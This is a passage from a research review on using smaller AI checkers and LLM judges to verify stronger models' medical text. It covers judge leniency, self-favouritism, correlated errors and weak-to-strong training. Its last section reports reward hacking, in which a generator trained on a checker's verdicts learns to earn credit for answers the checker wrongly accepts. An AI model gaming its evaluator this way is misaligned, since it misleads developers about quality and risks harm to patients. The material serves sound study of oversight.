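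The researchers next had Llama-3.1-70B write ten explanations for each of 300 hospital patients, with no planted errors. The 8-billion-parameter checker ranked the ten, and GPT-4o judged whether each explanation's reasoning followed from the evidence it quoted. The explanations that the checker ranked first passed 56.7% of the time, compared with 53.0% for all ten, so using the checker to choose an explanation would have gained less than four percentage points over choosing at random. The checker was better at spotting the worst explanation, since those it ranked last passed 42.3% of the time.

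The two tests differ in difficulty as well as in the source of the errors. An explanation with several corrupted steps is easy to tell from a clean one, while ten attempts by the same model may be equally good or bad. GPT-4o's verdicts are also an imperfect standard, and they did not cover all the error types the checker had learned. Still, a developer who saw only the 98.8% would expect the checker to perform far better than it did.

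This is one of the few medical tests in which the checker was much smaller than the generator, with about a ninth of the parameters. Whether it was also less skilled depends on the task. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B was worse than the 70-billion-parameter version at predicting deaths from full patient records. But when both were given evidence already selected by *EviGen*, the smaller model's explanations were faithful to that evidence slightly more often (58.8% against 56.3%).

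### A 4-billion-parameter checker and the physicians

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes MedVAL-4B, a model that compares AI-written medical text with its source, such as a summary with the full radiology report. It grades the text's risk on four levels, from none to high, and was trained without labels from physicians.

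GPT-4o supplied the examples. It wrote an accurate version of each text, then another with errors of a chosen severity, δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o also graded both versions on that scale, and the researchers measured how well its grades matched the instructions. If *c* is the grade of the accurate version and *a* the grade of the altered one, then

agreement = 1 − [c² + (a − δ)² + (a − c − δ)²] / 6

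Aali and colleagues kept examples that scored at least 0.9, which in practice allows one grade to be off by one risk level but not by two. They trained Qwen3-4B on the 1,131 of 2,000 examples that remained, and its average F1 score over the four risk levels rose from 42.8% to 52.7%. When Qwen3-4B generated and graded its own examples, the score reached only 43.3%, so nearly all of the improvement depended on the larger model.

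Twelve physicians then graded 840 AI-written texts. If the two higher risk levels count as unsafe, MedVAL-4B caught 84% of unsafe texts and flagged 25% of safe ones. Before training, it had caught 86% of unsafe texts and flagged 36% of safe ones, so training mainly reduced false alarms. GPT-4o, without special training, also caught 84% of unsafe texts but flagged only 14% of safe ones. If 5% of texts were unsafe, about 15% of MedVAL-4B's flags would be correct, compared with 24% of GPT-4o's.

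The paper reports that GPT-4o was statistically no worse than a single physician, within a margin of five points of F1. This result doesn't cover MedVAL-4B, the small checker. The test used 90 texts that several physicians had graded, and compared GPT-4o and one randomly chosen physician with the majority view. MedVAL-4B's closest comparison with physicians covers 190 summaries of chest X-ray reports. Its risk grades had a correlation of 0.83 with the physicians' grades, about the same as GPT-4o's after training.

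That result is strong for one kind of short text but may not extend to others. On 85 notes written from doctor-patient consultations, training lowered the small checker's F1 score from 55% to 49%. Of the texts in the six tasks, these notes are the closest to what an AI scribe produces.

MedVAL-4B is smaller than GPT-4o and less accurate at grading, but the study did not test it as a weak checker of a strong generator's natural errors. Aali and colleagues instructed the generator to put errors into about three-quarters of the test texts. It often strayed from the instructions and made its own mistakes, so the texts contain both requested and natural errors. The study also did not measure how well the generator performed when asked to be accurate.

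### When feedback makes answers worse

A checker, trained or not, can do more damage when its verdicts feed back into the generator. Jin and colleagues tested this with their six small models on questions about medical images. Each model answered a question, checked its own answer, and revised it using the verdict and explanation, for five turns. Because each model checked itself, the checker was as skilled as the generator, not weaker.

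Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong when the checker approved them. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them. Since accuracy fell overall, the loop must have spoiled more right answers than it corrected wrong ones, so it did not meet the break-even condition for revision.

Feedback can correct an answer only if the checker rejects it and the generator finds a better one. The models mostly failed to reject wrong answers. At some point in the five turns, they accepted 88% of the answers that had started out wrong.

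Jin and colleagues then replaced the ordinary check with MirageCheck, a procedure that builds on their test of the one visible feature separating an accepted answer from the model's second attempt. The model describes that feature, and another run decides which of the two answers the description supports. The original answer stands only if the description supports it.

Outside the loop, MirageCheck raised average sensitivity from under 30% to about 60%, but it also raised false alarms from about 16% to 38% of correct answers. Inside the loop, it cut the share of initially wrong answers that the checker ever accepted from 88% to 43%. Accuracy after five turns was 41.3%, almost the same as at the start, so the better check prevented the damage but did not produce better answers. This is probably because the models often had no better answer after a justified rejection, and false alarms sent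 correct answers back for needless revision.

Developers who use a checker's verdicts to train the generator face a further risk, because the generator may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.

### How far retrieved evidence can replace skill

A checker with access to medical sources can compare a claim with a text instead of relying on what it learned in training. This should help small models most, since they have stored fewer facts, but the measured benefit so far is small. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-7B as the generator, Zhang and colleagues found that a checker trained without search raised MedQA accuracy from 61.0% to 69.6%, and that search added another 0.9 points. With AlphaMed-7B, search added 1.0 point. The final scores differ from those in the main experiment, so the gains are more informative than the totals.

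One example in the Med-TIV paper suggests why search adds so little. A man with bladder cancer develops ringing in his ears and hearing loss a week after chemotherapy, and the question asks how the responsible drug works. The generator named taxanes, a group of cancer drugs, as the cause. Med-TIV searched for the side effects of cisplatin, confirmed that it damages hearing, and correctly rejected the answer. But it searched for cisplatin only because it already associated that drug with bladder cancer. A checker without this knowledge might have looked up taxanes, found that they can also affect hearing, and accepted the wrong answer.

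In *VeReaFine* (Phasook, Pitijaroonpong and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter checker selects relevant passages and can request more if something is missing. A 7-billion-parameter generator drafts an answer from those passages. The checker then marks each claim as supported or unsupported, and the generator revises the unsupported ones.

Two small models with good sources can come close to a much larger one, at least on some tasks. On one type of multi-step question, the generator alone identified 51% of the expected reasoning steps, the full system 75%, and a 32-billion-parameter medical model working without the system 83%. On short questions about why a given answer was wrong, the small system slightly outscored the large model.

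The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from checking. The researchers did not test the generator with retrieved passages and no checker, because the contest they built the system for allowed only three entries. Better passages alone might account for most of the gain. The checker was also a medical reasoning model slightly larger than the generator, so it probably wasn't the weaker of the two.

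Evidence made a far larger difference to Ghafouri's judges, because most of the planted errors contradicted a fact in the agent's log about the patient. A textbook seldom contradicts a draft so directly. It may list a drug as dangerous in kidney failure, but the checker still has to find out that the patient has kidney failure and recognise that the warning applies.

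## AI judges compared with clinicians and with one another

Developers often justify a medical judge by showing that it agrees with clinicians. MedVAL-4B's risk grades, for example, agreed with those of physicians. But Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues note in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) that 13 of the 49 healthcare studies in the MedJUDGE review had no expert validation. The rest used a median of three experts. Even a judge that agrees with clinicians on nearly every case can miss most of the dangerous ones, and several judges can agree with one another because they make the same mistakes.

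### How agreement can hide missed errors

Abou Mrad and colleagues give a constructed example in which clinicians and an AI judge each read 100 AI-written notes and decide whether each note kept an instruction to seek emergency care. The clinicians find five unsafe notes.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: unsafe | 0 | 5 |
| Clinicians: safe | 5 | 90 |

The judge agrees with the clinicians on 90% of the notes but catches none of the unsafe ones. If 50 notes had been unsafe and the judge had made the same ten mistakes, agreement would still be 90%, but sensitivity would rise from zero to 90%.

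Statistics that correct for chance agreement do not always reveal the problem. Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the table it is −0.05, which is a clear warning, but Gwet's AC1, an alternative for cases where one label is rare, is 0.89. AC1 can even be higher for the worse judge. Suppose one judge passes all 100 notes, including five unsafe ones, while another catches all five but also flags five safe notes. Both agree with the clinicians on 95 notes. AC1 is 0.95 for the first judge and 0.94 for the second, whereas kappa is 0 for the first and 0.64 for the second.

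Real evaluations run into the same difficulty. In *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges*, Diekmann, Fensore and colleagues (2025) had five open models grade 1,080 answers to health questions. The answers came from small models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, and several of the judges were much larger. On average, the judges matched the human labels 95% of the time for inappropriate or incorrect content and 97% for bias. But the researchers acknowledge that the labels were too lopsided for these figures to show whether the judges would detect such problems when they occur. A small extra test, in which ChatGPT wrote 35 plausible answers that contradicted medical consensus, was more informative. The judges failed on only one, which wrongly linked a tick-borne disease to unpasteurised milk.

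Majority voting among judges can remove a rare label. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether models give in to simulated emergency patients. On that question, the majority vote of three judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians (kappa 0.96 and 0.94). The physicians labelled 5% and 11% of the 95 conversations as avoidance, in which the model neither gives in nor refuses. The majority vote never produced this label. Gemini 2.5 Flash had applied it to 7% of conversations, but the other two judges outvoted it every time.

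### Two comparisons with hospital experts

Gershon and colleagues (2026, *npj Digital Medicine*) compared AI judges with physicians on answers from a paediatric decision-support system. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the judges agreed with the physicians when grading safety on a scale. But when the prompt asked for a pass or a fail, the judges passed 89 to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe, a sensitivity of at most 11%.

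The difference between the two formats suggests that the judges may have detected some of the problems but not treated them as serious enough to fail an answer. If so, a developer could ask for a graded score and choose the cut-off using cases that physicians have already labelled. This would help only if the scores separate unsafe answers from safe ones, which agreement across the whole scale doesn't guarantee. The judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians, and panels of different models came no closer to the physicians than the best single judge did.

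In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, published in the same journal, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open models of 24 to 235 billion parameters on German texts from a university hospital. In the task closest to live checking, the judges looked for errors in sections of letters to cancer patients. They caught 13% to 90% of the errors that experts had marked as major or critical, depending on the model and the prompt.

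The setup that caught 90% of the errors, Qwen3-235B with detailed rules in its prompt, had the lowest AC1, at 0.52 against a median of about 0.84. It raised many false alarms, which AC1 penalised heavily. A version of the same model that reasons before answering raised fewer false alarms but caught only 62% of the errors. A hospital that ranked the judges by agreement would have put the most sensitive one last. That might be the right choice if clinicians have no time for false alarms, but a hospital looking only at the agreement score couldn't tell that it was accepting more missed errors in exchange for fewer false alarms.

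The judges were also biased towards AI writing. Experts preferred clinicians' discharge summaries to Qwen3-235B's summaries of the same cases in 85% of comparisons, while the judge gpt-oss-120b preferred the clinicians' versions in 66%. When Pakull and colleagues swapped the order of the two summaries, the judges reversed 17 to 34% of their choices, and every judge shifted towards the AI version more often than towards the human one. Qwen3-235B was also one of the judges, but models from other developers shifted further towards its summaries than it did. The researchers therefore attribute the effect mainly to a shared preference for the style of AI text rather than to a model recognising its own work.

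Four of the six judges were smaller than Qwen3-235B, the model that generated the summaries, an unusual arrangement in clinical studies. The two smallest judges were the most easily swayed. MedGemma 27B shifted towards the AI version in 32% of pairs and towards the human version in 2%. For Magistral, which has 24 billion parameters, the figures were 24% and 5%. Small size may be part of the reason, but the models also differ in training and developer. These results measure preferences between whole texts, not how often a small judge would miss a specific mistake by Qwen3-235B.

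Pakull and colleagues also report that the judges departed furthest from the experts on cases where the experts were unanimous, but the measure they used is stricter on those cases by design. A simpler measure, the average distance between the judge's score and the experts' median, was slightly smaller on unanimous cases than on the others.

### Leniency when information is missing

Even some of the strongest models available can be too lenient as judges. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) took 50 health conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Four models answered the shortened versions: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is smaller and cheaper than the other three. In a good answer, the model would say that something was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. The same four models then judged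 all 200 answers.

Two independent clinicians labelled 50 of the answers without seeing the judges' verdicts or knowing which model had written each answer. The stricter clinician found 24 answers overconfident, and the other found 15. The table uses each clinician in turn as the reference. Its last row shows how the other clinician would have scored as a checker, calculated from how often the two agreed.

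| Checker | Caught, strict reference | False alarms, strict reference | Caught, lenient reference | False alarms, lenient reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 of 24 | 1 of 26 | 6 of 15 | 2 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 7 of 15 | 3 of 35 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 7 of 15 | 7 of 35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 10 of 15 | 7 of 35 |
| The other clinician | 13 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 13 of 15 | 11 of 35 |

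When the stricter clinician's ratings were treated as correct, all four judges made far more lenient errors than strict ones. GPT-5.5, for example, passed 17 overconfident answers and wrongly flagged one good answer. When the more lenient clinician's ratings were used instead, the imbalance remained for GPT-5.5 and Claude but largely disappeared for the other two. Grok matched the stricter clinician slightly better than the other clinician did, so its apparent leniency is no greater than a normal difference of opinion between clinicians. That doesn't explain GPT-5.5's leniency, because it missed more than half of the overconfident answers whichever clinician's ratings were used.

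Gemini 3.5 Flash, the weakest of the four models, caught more overconfident answers than GPT-5.5 or Claude by the stricter standard and about as many by the other, so it was not the most lenient judge. With 50 answers, this is only weak evidence, but it is consistent with the task depending more on a judge's threshold for overconfidence than on its medical knowledge.

Some of the deletions were poor tests. An audit of the 33 different prompts behind the 50 answers found that 24 broke off mid-word and 14 could still be answered. The judges were no less lenient on the 28 answers where clinical information was truly missing. However, Afrasyab, who founded the company that paid for the study, carried out this audit alone. Afrasyab was also a third rater, but the counts in the table leave out those ratings.

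The leniency of AI judges varies. In another study by Afrasyab, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), the main judge called 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while a majority of physicians called only 6.7% unsafe. The judge flagged every answer that the physicians' majority considered unsafe, but that majority agreed with only 15% of its flags. Small changes in instructions can also make a judge much stricter or more lenient. In an audit of three commercial AI scribes, cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9% to 79%.

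The clinicians' labels need checking too. The second Afrasyab study discarded one physician's ratings of a set of answers because the physician had called 88% of them unsafe, after calling 6% unsafe in an earlier set, and had given nearly identical reasons for most of them. Even careful experts can disagree about what counts as an error, and when they do, a judge's measured sensitivity depends on which expert the researchers ask. In an audit of 124 urology consultations, also cited by Abou Mrad and colleagues, three urologists had only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful.

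### When the judge and the generator share a provider

In the missing-information study, GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges approved an average of 70% of them. GPT-5.5 was also the most lenient judge of the other models' answers, which accounts for some of the difference. After adjusting for this leniency, Afrasyab estimated that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers by about 11 percentage points. The estimate was also 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude.

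Across the four models, judges' tendency to favour answers from their own provider was only just statistically significant. The test compared the real pairing of judges and generators with all 24 possible pairings. The real one gave the strongest effect, so the p-value was 1 in 24, or about 0.04, which is the lowest the test can produce. The effect for GPT-5.5 alone could be due to chance.

The effect was still large enough to change GPT-5.5's ranking. By its own verdicts, GPT-5.5 was overconfident in 14% of its answers, which made it the second-best model. According to the other three judges, the figure was 30%, close to the worst. A developer who has a model check its own answers could believe the error rate is half what outside judges would report.

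The study included only one model from each provider, so every same-provider judgement was a model judging itself. Clinical pipelines more commonly have a small model check a larger one from the same provider, and the results can't show whether the small model would favour the larger one. Lu and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and general knowledge suggest that it would, because stronger checkers accepted more wrong answers from their own family. In medicine, *Who Judges the Judge?*, by Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues, found that judges' verdicts on French medical answers depended on which source had written the answer.

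### The same verdict for different reasons

A judge can correctly mark an answer as flawed but misidentify the flaw. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini, Llama 3.3-70B and a medically trained Llama model of the same size whether answers to patients' questions left out important information. In one set, clinicians had marked the omissions in 540 answers by five models, none larger than the two 70-billion-parameter judges.

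The judges' scores barely separated complete answers from incomplete ones. Given one of each from this set, a judge would score the complete answer higher 49% to 56% of the time, depending on the judge and the scoring criteria, while guessing would give 50%. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers using these scores, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all answers, which is no better than choosing answers at random.

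DeLucia and colleagues then compared the judge's and clinician's reasons when both had called an answer incomplete. The judge named the clinician's main concern in only 24.6% of these cases. In 45.2% the concerns overlapped, and in 30.2% they had nothing in common. One answer was about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician called it incomplete because it did not warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, and the judge because it did not explain when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia that can make exercise unsafe.

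The judge's points may well have been sensible, but a revision based on them would not address the clinician's concern. This case would still count as a success in an ordinary sensitivity figure. On a second set of answers, GPT-5 mini caught 68% of those labelled incomplete. If it identified the main concern in a quarter of the answers it caught, a revision loop would receive the right instruction for only about 17% of incomplete answers.

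Most of the judges' false alarms concerned details that the clinicians considered optional. When the judges missed an incomplete answer, they usually hadn't mentioned the omission. On the simplest scoring scale, adding example verdicts to the prompt cut the share of misses with no mention of the omission from 77% to 50%. But the judges then more often mentioned an omission and called it minor, so they were still poor at separating complete answers from incomplete ones.

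GPT-5 mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the reasons matched, so the exact percentages are uncertain. In the second set, clinicians wrote the criteria for a complete answer, but GPT-4.1 applied them. Neither problem affects the near-random scores on the first set, where clinicians marked the omissions themselves.

### How often models make the same mistake

In the missing-information study, the four AI judges missed the same overconfident answers more often than chance would predict. By the stricter clinician's standard, 24 answers were overconfident, and the judges individually missed 17, 16, 12 and 9 of them. If their misses had been independent, all four would have missed about two of the same answers, but all four missed eight. By the more lenient clinician's standard, all four missed five of 15, compared with about one expected by chance.

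Using all four judges as a panel adds little to using Grok alone. If a flag from any of the four counted, the panel would catch 16 of the 24 overconfident answers and raise three false alarms. Grok alone caught 15 and raised two false alarms.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures the problem on a much larger scale. The researchers took multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong and counted how often the models had chosen the same wrong option. This avoids the common mistake of counting all agreement, since two good models agree on most questions by being right. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and over 14,000 questions, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%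 for random choice.

More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On the first leaderboard, the researchers' statistical model implies that two models from different companies would choose the same wrong option about 74% of the time if both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, compared with 60% if both were average. Coming from the same company added only about 2 percentage points on that leaderboard but nearly 7 on the second, where a shared base architecture added another 8.

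The researchers also used some models' answers as the key for marking other models. These judges overrated weaker models because they accepted errors that both had made, and underrated stronger models because they marked down correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A weak checker that relies on its own answers would therefore underrate a strong generator while still accepting the mistakes they share.

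AI judges also agreed more with one another than with people when rating open-ended health answers. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) had 14 models choose the better of two answers to community-health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The models agreed with one another with a kappa of 0.45, but with people at only 0.13. The dataset combined the human ratings into one, so it can't be used to measure how well people agreed among themselves.

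A second set covered health, finance and everyday life, with three separate raters per answer. On whether an answer met checkable requirements, judges correlated with people (0.42) nearly as well as people correlated with one another (0.47). On whether it contained made-up content, the correlation was 0.24 between judges and people and 0.36 between people. The judges agreed with one another on that question about as well as people did, so their agreement didn't show that they were right. Averaging more judges moved the scores closer to the judges' shared view rather than to the human one.

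### Judges that work differently

A developer might hope to avoid shared errors by choosing a checker that works differently. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this by comparing two "decision models", Jev and Decider, with three ordinary language-model judges. A decision model reads a text and a list of criteria, and returns a probability for each permitted verdict without writing an explanation. The comparison used 5,003 judgements of essays, conversations, chemistry answers and health advice.

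The decision models were often about as accurate as the ordinary judges, which cost 16 to 357 times as much, but the two groups made many of the same mistakes. The researchers took Jev's 84 most confident errors on criteria with several levels, 12 from each of seven sets of texts, and found that the three ordinary judges repeated Jev's wrong verdict 96% of the time. They estimated that this rate would have been 50% if the judges' errors were independent of Jev's, based on how often each judge gave the same wrong verdict on other texts with the same criterion and human label. For Decider, the judges repeated the wrong verdict 86.5% of the time, compared with an estimated 48% for independent errors.

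The overlap was smaller on health advice, where the criteria have only two possible verdicts. The ordinary judges repeated 44% of Decider's most confident errors there, compared with an expected 25%. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 95% of Jev's most confident errors on the other sets.

These shared errors limited the value of a two-stage system. Rao and Callison-Burch simulated a system that accepts a decision model's verdict when its confidence is high and otherwise asks an ordinary judge. With the cheaper ordinary judges, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold on the test data. It often cut the cost by more than half, so a decision model can be a good replacement for an expensive judge. A decision model is much less useful as a second opinion, because the system never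 sends its most confident mistakes to the ordinary judge.

### Whether shared errors are really errors

Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that the key marks as wrong, which could explain why more accurate models seem to share more errors. Suppose the key is wrong on 3% of four-option questions, and two models both give the true answer to these. When both models are really wrong, they choose the same option a third of the time, as expected by chance. If both are really wrong on the same 30% of questions, they will give the same answer on 39% of the questions where both are marked wrong. If they are stronger and both are really wrong on only 5%, the figure rises to 58%.

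However, bad labels are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. To raise the average from 33% to 60% on the first leaderboard, the answer key would have to be wrong on about 40% of the questions that a typical pair of models both missed. On the second leaderboard, it would have to be wrong on about a third. Error rates that high are conceivable for the best models, which miss few questions, but much less so for average ones. Bad labels are not a problem with planted errors, because the researcher knows what is wrong, and Ghafouri's judges still missed many of the same planted errors.

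The objection applies more strongly to the 96% figure for Jev. Of Jev's 72 most confident errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on texts where the raters disagreed. The judges may have sided with a reasonable minority in some of those cases. The other ten errors, on texts where the raters were unanimous, are too few to show how often judges share clear mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* acknowledges that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and that better models may prefer them. If so, models can share errors without having learned them from the same data. In a clinical pipeline, the shared error matters more than its cause. If a drug is the obvious choice for a condition but dangerous for one patient, a generator and a checker may both choose it for sensible reasons, and the patient will still get the wrong drug. Bad labels, by contrast,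 make shared errors seem more dangerous than they are.

### What independence costs in skill

Since accurate models share more errors, a weaker checker from another family should be less likely to repeat a strong generator's mistakes. It will also make more mistakes of its own. For a checker that works out its own answer and flags every draft that differs,

sensitivity = 1 − *wg*

where *w* is the share of the generator's errors on which the checker is also wrong, and *g* is the share of those on which it gives the same wrong answer. The leaderboard results suggest a *g* of about 74% for two strong models from different companies and about 58% for a strong and a weak one.

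Suppose the generator gets 10 of 1,000 drafts wrong. A strong checker also gets 80% of those 10 cases wrong, along with 2% of the 990 cases the generator got right. A weak checker gets 90% of the first group and 15% of the second group wrong. These percentages are invented, and real ones would depend on the task.

| | Strong checker | Weak checker |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 74% | 58% |
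| Sensitivity | 41% | 48% |
| Errors caught, out of 10 | about 4 | about 5 |
| False alarms | 20 | 149 |

The weak checker catches about one more error but raises nearly 130 more false alarms. If it got all ten of the generator's difficult cases wrong, its sensitivity would fall to 42% and it would lose almost all of its advantage. That could easily happen, because a strong generator's errors are mostly on hard cases.

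Experiments outside medicine also suggest that skill often matters more than independence. In a simulation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, companies used different models to rank job applicants. They hired the best applicants when they used the newest models, which were more accurate but shared more errors than a random selection of models. Lu and colleagues found that checkers from another model family helped most, but this only justifies preferring another family when the checkers have similar skill.

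The trade-off is milder when the checker doesn't have to solve the case. A weak model that only compares a reported potassium level with the chart may raise few false alarms, and choosing one from another model family has little downside. An ordinary program that applies a dosing rule is likely to make different errors from any language model, as Ghafouri's program did.

To find out how independent its checkers are, a hospital has to count the errors they miss together. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the cases that no judge flagged, without seeing the verdicts, and that developers report how often their judges make the same errors. This takes a lot of reading when errors are rare. If 1% of drafts contain an error, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen drafts to find 100 errors on which to compare the checkers.

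## Training a strong model on a weaker checker's verdicts

Clinicians rarely have time to label thousands of drafts, so developers may want to train a strong model on a weaker checker's verdicts. A strong model trained on those verdicts to judge drafts sometimes becomes more accurate than the checker. But when developers reward a model for writing drafts that the checker accepts, the model often learns to exploit the checker's mistakes.

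### How a student can outperform its teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, asked how people might one day supervise models more capable than themselves. They used a small model in place of the people and trained models in three runs:

1. A small model, the teacher, learns a task from correct answers. It then labels new questions and gets some of them wrong.
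2. A large model, the student, learns the task from the teacher's labels.
3. Another copy of the large model learns from correct answers, which shows the best the student could have done. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. The student can outperform its teacher because a large model has already learned a great deal, and the teacher's labels mainly specify which task to perform.

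On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest teacher, the largest student recovered only about a quarter of it. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to reinforce the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they differed from the teacher's.

The results were much worse for reward modelling, the task closest to checking, in which a model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. One likely reason is that large models could already do many of the language tasks after seeing a few examples, whereas the preferences of a particular group of raters are harder to draw out of them. Students also copied their teachers' mistakes. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's accuracy on preferences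 often rose early in training and then fell.

The experiment shows how much a strong model can learn from a weak model's labels. The weak model never checks the strong model's answers, so the results are not evidence that it can catch the strong model's errors. In the example above, the weak model is still wrong 40% of the time after the strong model has become more accurate. A hospital that trained a strong checker this way would also have to run it, and would lose the savings that made a small checker attractive.

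### Which mistakes a student corrects

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student corrects its teacher when it can't copy the teacher's mistakes without making other errors. For this to happen, the cases the teacher got wrong must resemble many that it got right, and the student must usually give similar cases the same verdict.

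A simplified version shows how this works. Take all the cases with the same correct verdict, and suppose the teacher gets a share α of them wrong. Pick any sizeable group of these mistakes, making up a share *u* of the total. The theory requires that the correctly labelled cases resembling this group make up more than *cu* of all the correctly labelled ones, where *c* measures how widely the resemblance spreads. A student that always treats similar cases alike can copy the group's mistakes only by getting those correctly labelled cases wrong too. It then matches the teacher on αu more cases but contradicts it on more than (1 − α)cu others. Copying therefore makes the student fit its training labels less well if

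c ≥ α / (1 − α)

For a teacher that is wrong 20% of the time, *c* must be at least 0.25.

Suppose a weak checker flags most tenfold overdoses but misses a few. A strong model trained on its verdicts will probably learn to flag them all if it treats overdoses alike. But if the checker passes nearly every note with a missing allergy, similar cases are mislabeled too, and the strong model will learn that such notes are acceptable. The second case is a real concern in medicine because ordinary judges in Fox and colleagues' tests could hardly tell notes with omissions from complete ones.

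A student can also train on its own answers instead of its teacher's labels when it is likely to be right. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) used a 1.8-billion-parameter teacher and trained a 14-billion-parameter student to estimate whether it could answer a question correctly. When the estimate was high, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise, it trained on the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions.

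| Questions | Teacher | Student using all the teacher's labels | Selective student | Ceiling | Gap recovered by selective student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 83.8% | 88.1% | 90.6% | 93.4% | 71% |
| Yes-or-no reading | 78.9% | 80.9% | 83.4% | 89.9% | 41% |
| Everyday situations | 79.1% | 81.4% | 83.9% | 89.7% | 45% |

The method needs some questions with known answers to train the student to identify which questions it can answer. With GPT-2, a much weaker teacher, the selective student recovered only 15% of the gap on the reading questions.

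*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports progress on preferences in experiments with a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then spent five days searching for better methods and recovered 97%.

The agents never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and see how much of the gap they had recovered. A developer with only a weak checker would have no such score to guide the search. One of the agents' best methods also failed to carry over to a production model. It gained half a point on Claude Sonnet 4, which could be due to chance.

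### Tests on medical data

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) included two medical tests. In one, a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher learned from Indian medical exam questions and then labelled American ones to train a 70-billion-parameter medical model, the student. The teacher got 25.7% right, the student 27.6% and the ceiling model 36.4%, so the student recovered about 18% of the gap between teacher and ceiling. But the questions had four options, so the teacher was barely better than chance (25%). The ceiling model also scored only half as much as the far smaller HuatuoGPT-o1 did on similar questions.

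In the other test, the teacher labelled microscope images of tissue from a hospital it had not seen in training. The teacher was right on 66.9% of images, the student on 67.8% and the ceiling model on 97.9%, so the student recovered only about 3% of the gap. The same two models recovered about 60% on everyday photographs of the kind the teacher had learned from. Jeon and colleagues raised the figure for tissue images to 21% by using three teachers and letting the student learn how much weight to give each. A hospital could face the same problem if it trained a model on verdicts from a checker built for another hospital's notes.

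No published weak-to-strong experiment appears to use verdicts on clinical notes or orders.

### Generators that learn to please a checker

When developers reward a generator for drafts that the checker accepts, the generator can earn more by writing better drafts or by writing drafts whose faults the checker misses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often the second happens. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to answer medical questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and the generator earned a higher reward when the checker judged that its answer met more of them. Three leading models that played no part in the training marked the same answers for comparison.

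With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the generator's reward rose steeply, but the scores from the outside models soon levelled off. Early in training, all three outside models rejected 39% of the criteria that the checker had newly marked as met, and by the end they rejected 65%. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120b as the checker, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

GPT-4o-mini was the weaker of the two checkers but probably no weaker than the 7-billion-parameter generator. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the run using this checker with generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of false credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points, so the stronger generators exploited the checker about as much as the smallest one did.

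Many of the false credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion, for example by mentioning a drug but not the reason for it. Others went to answers that were on topic but never made the required point. The two checkers made these mistakes in similar proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

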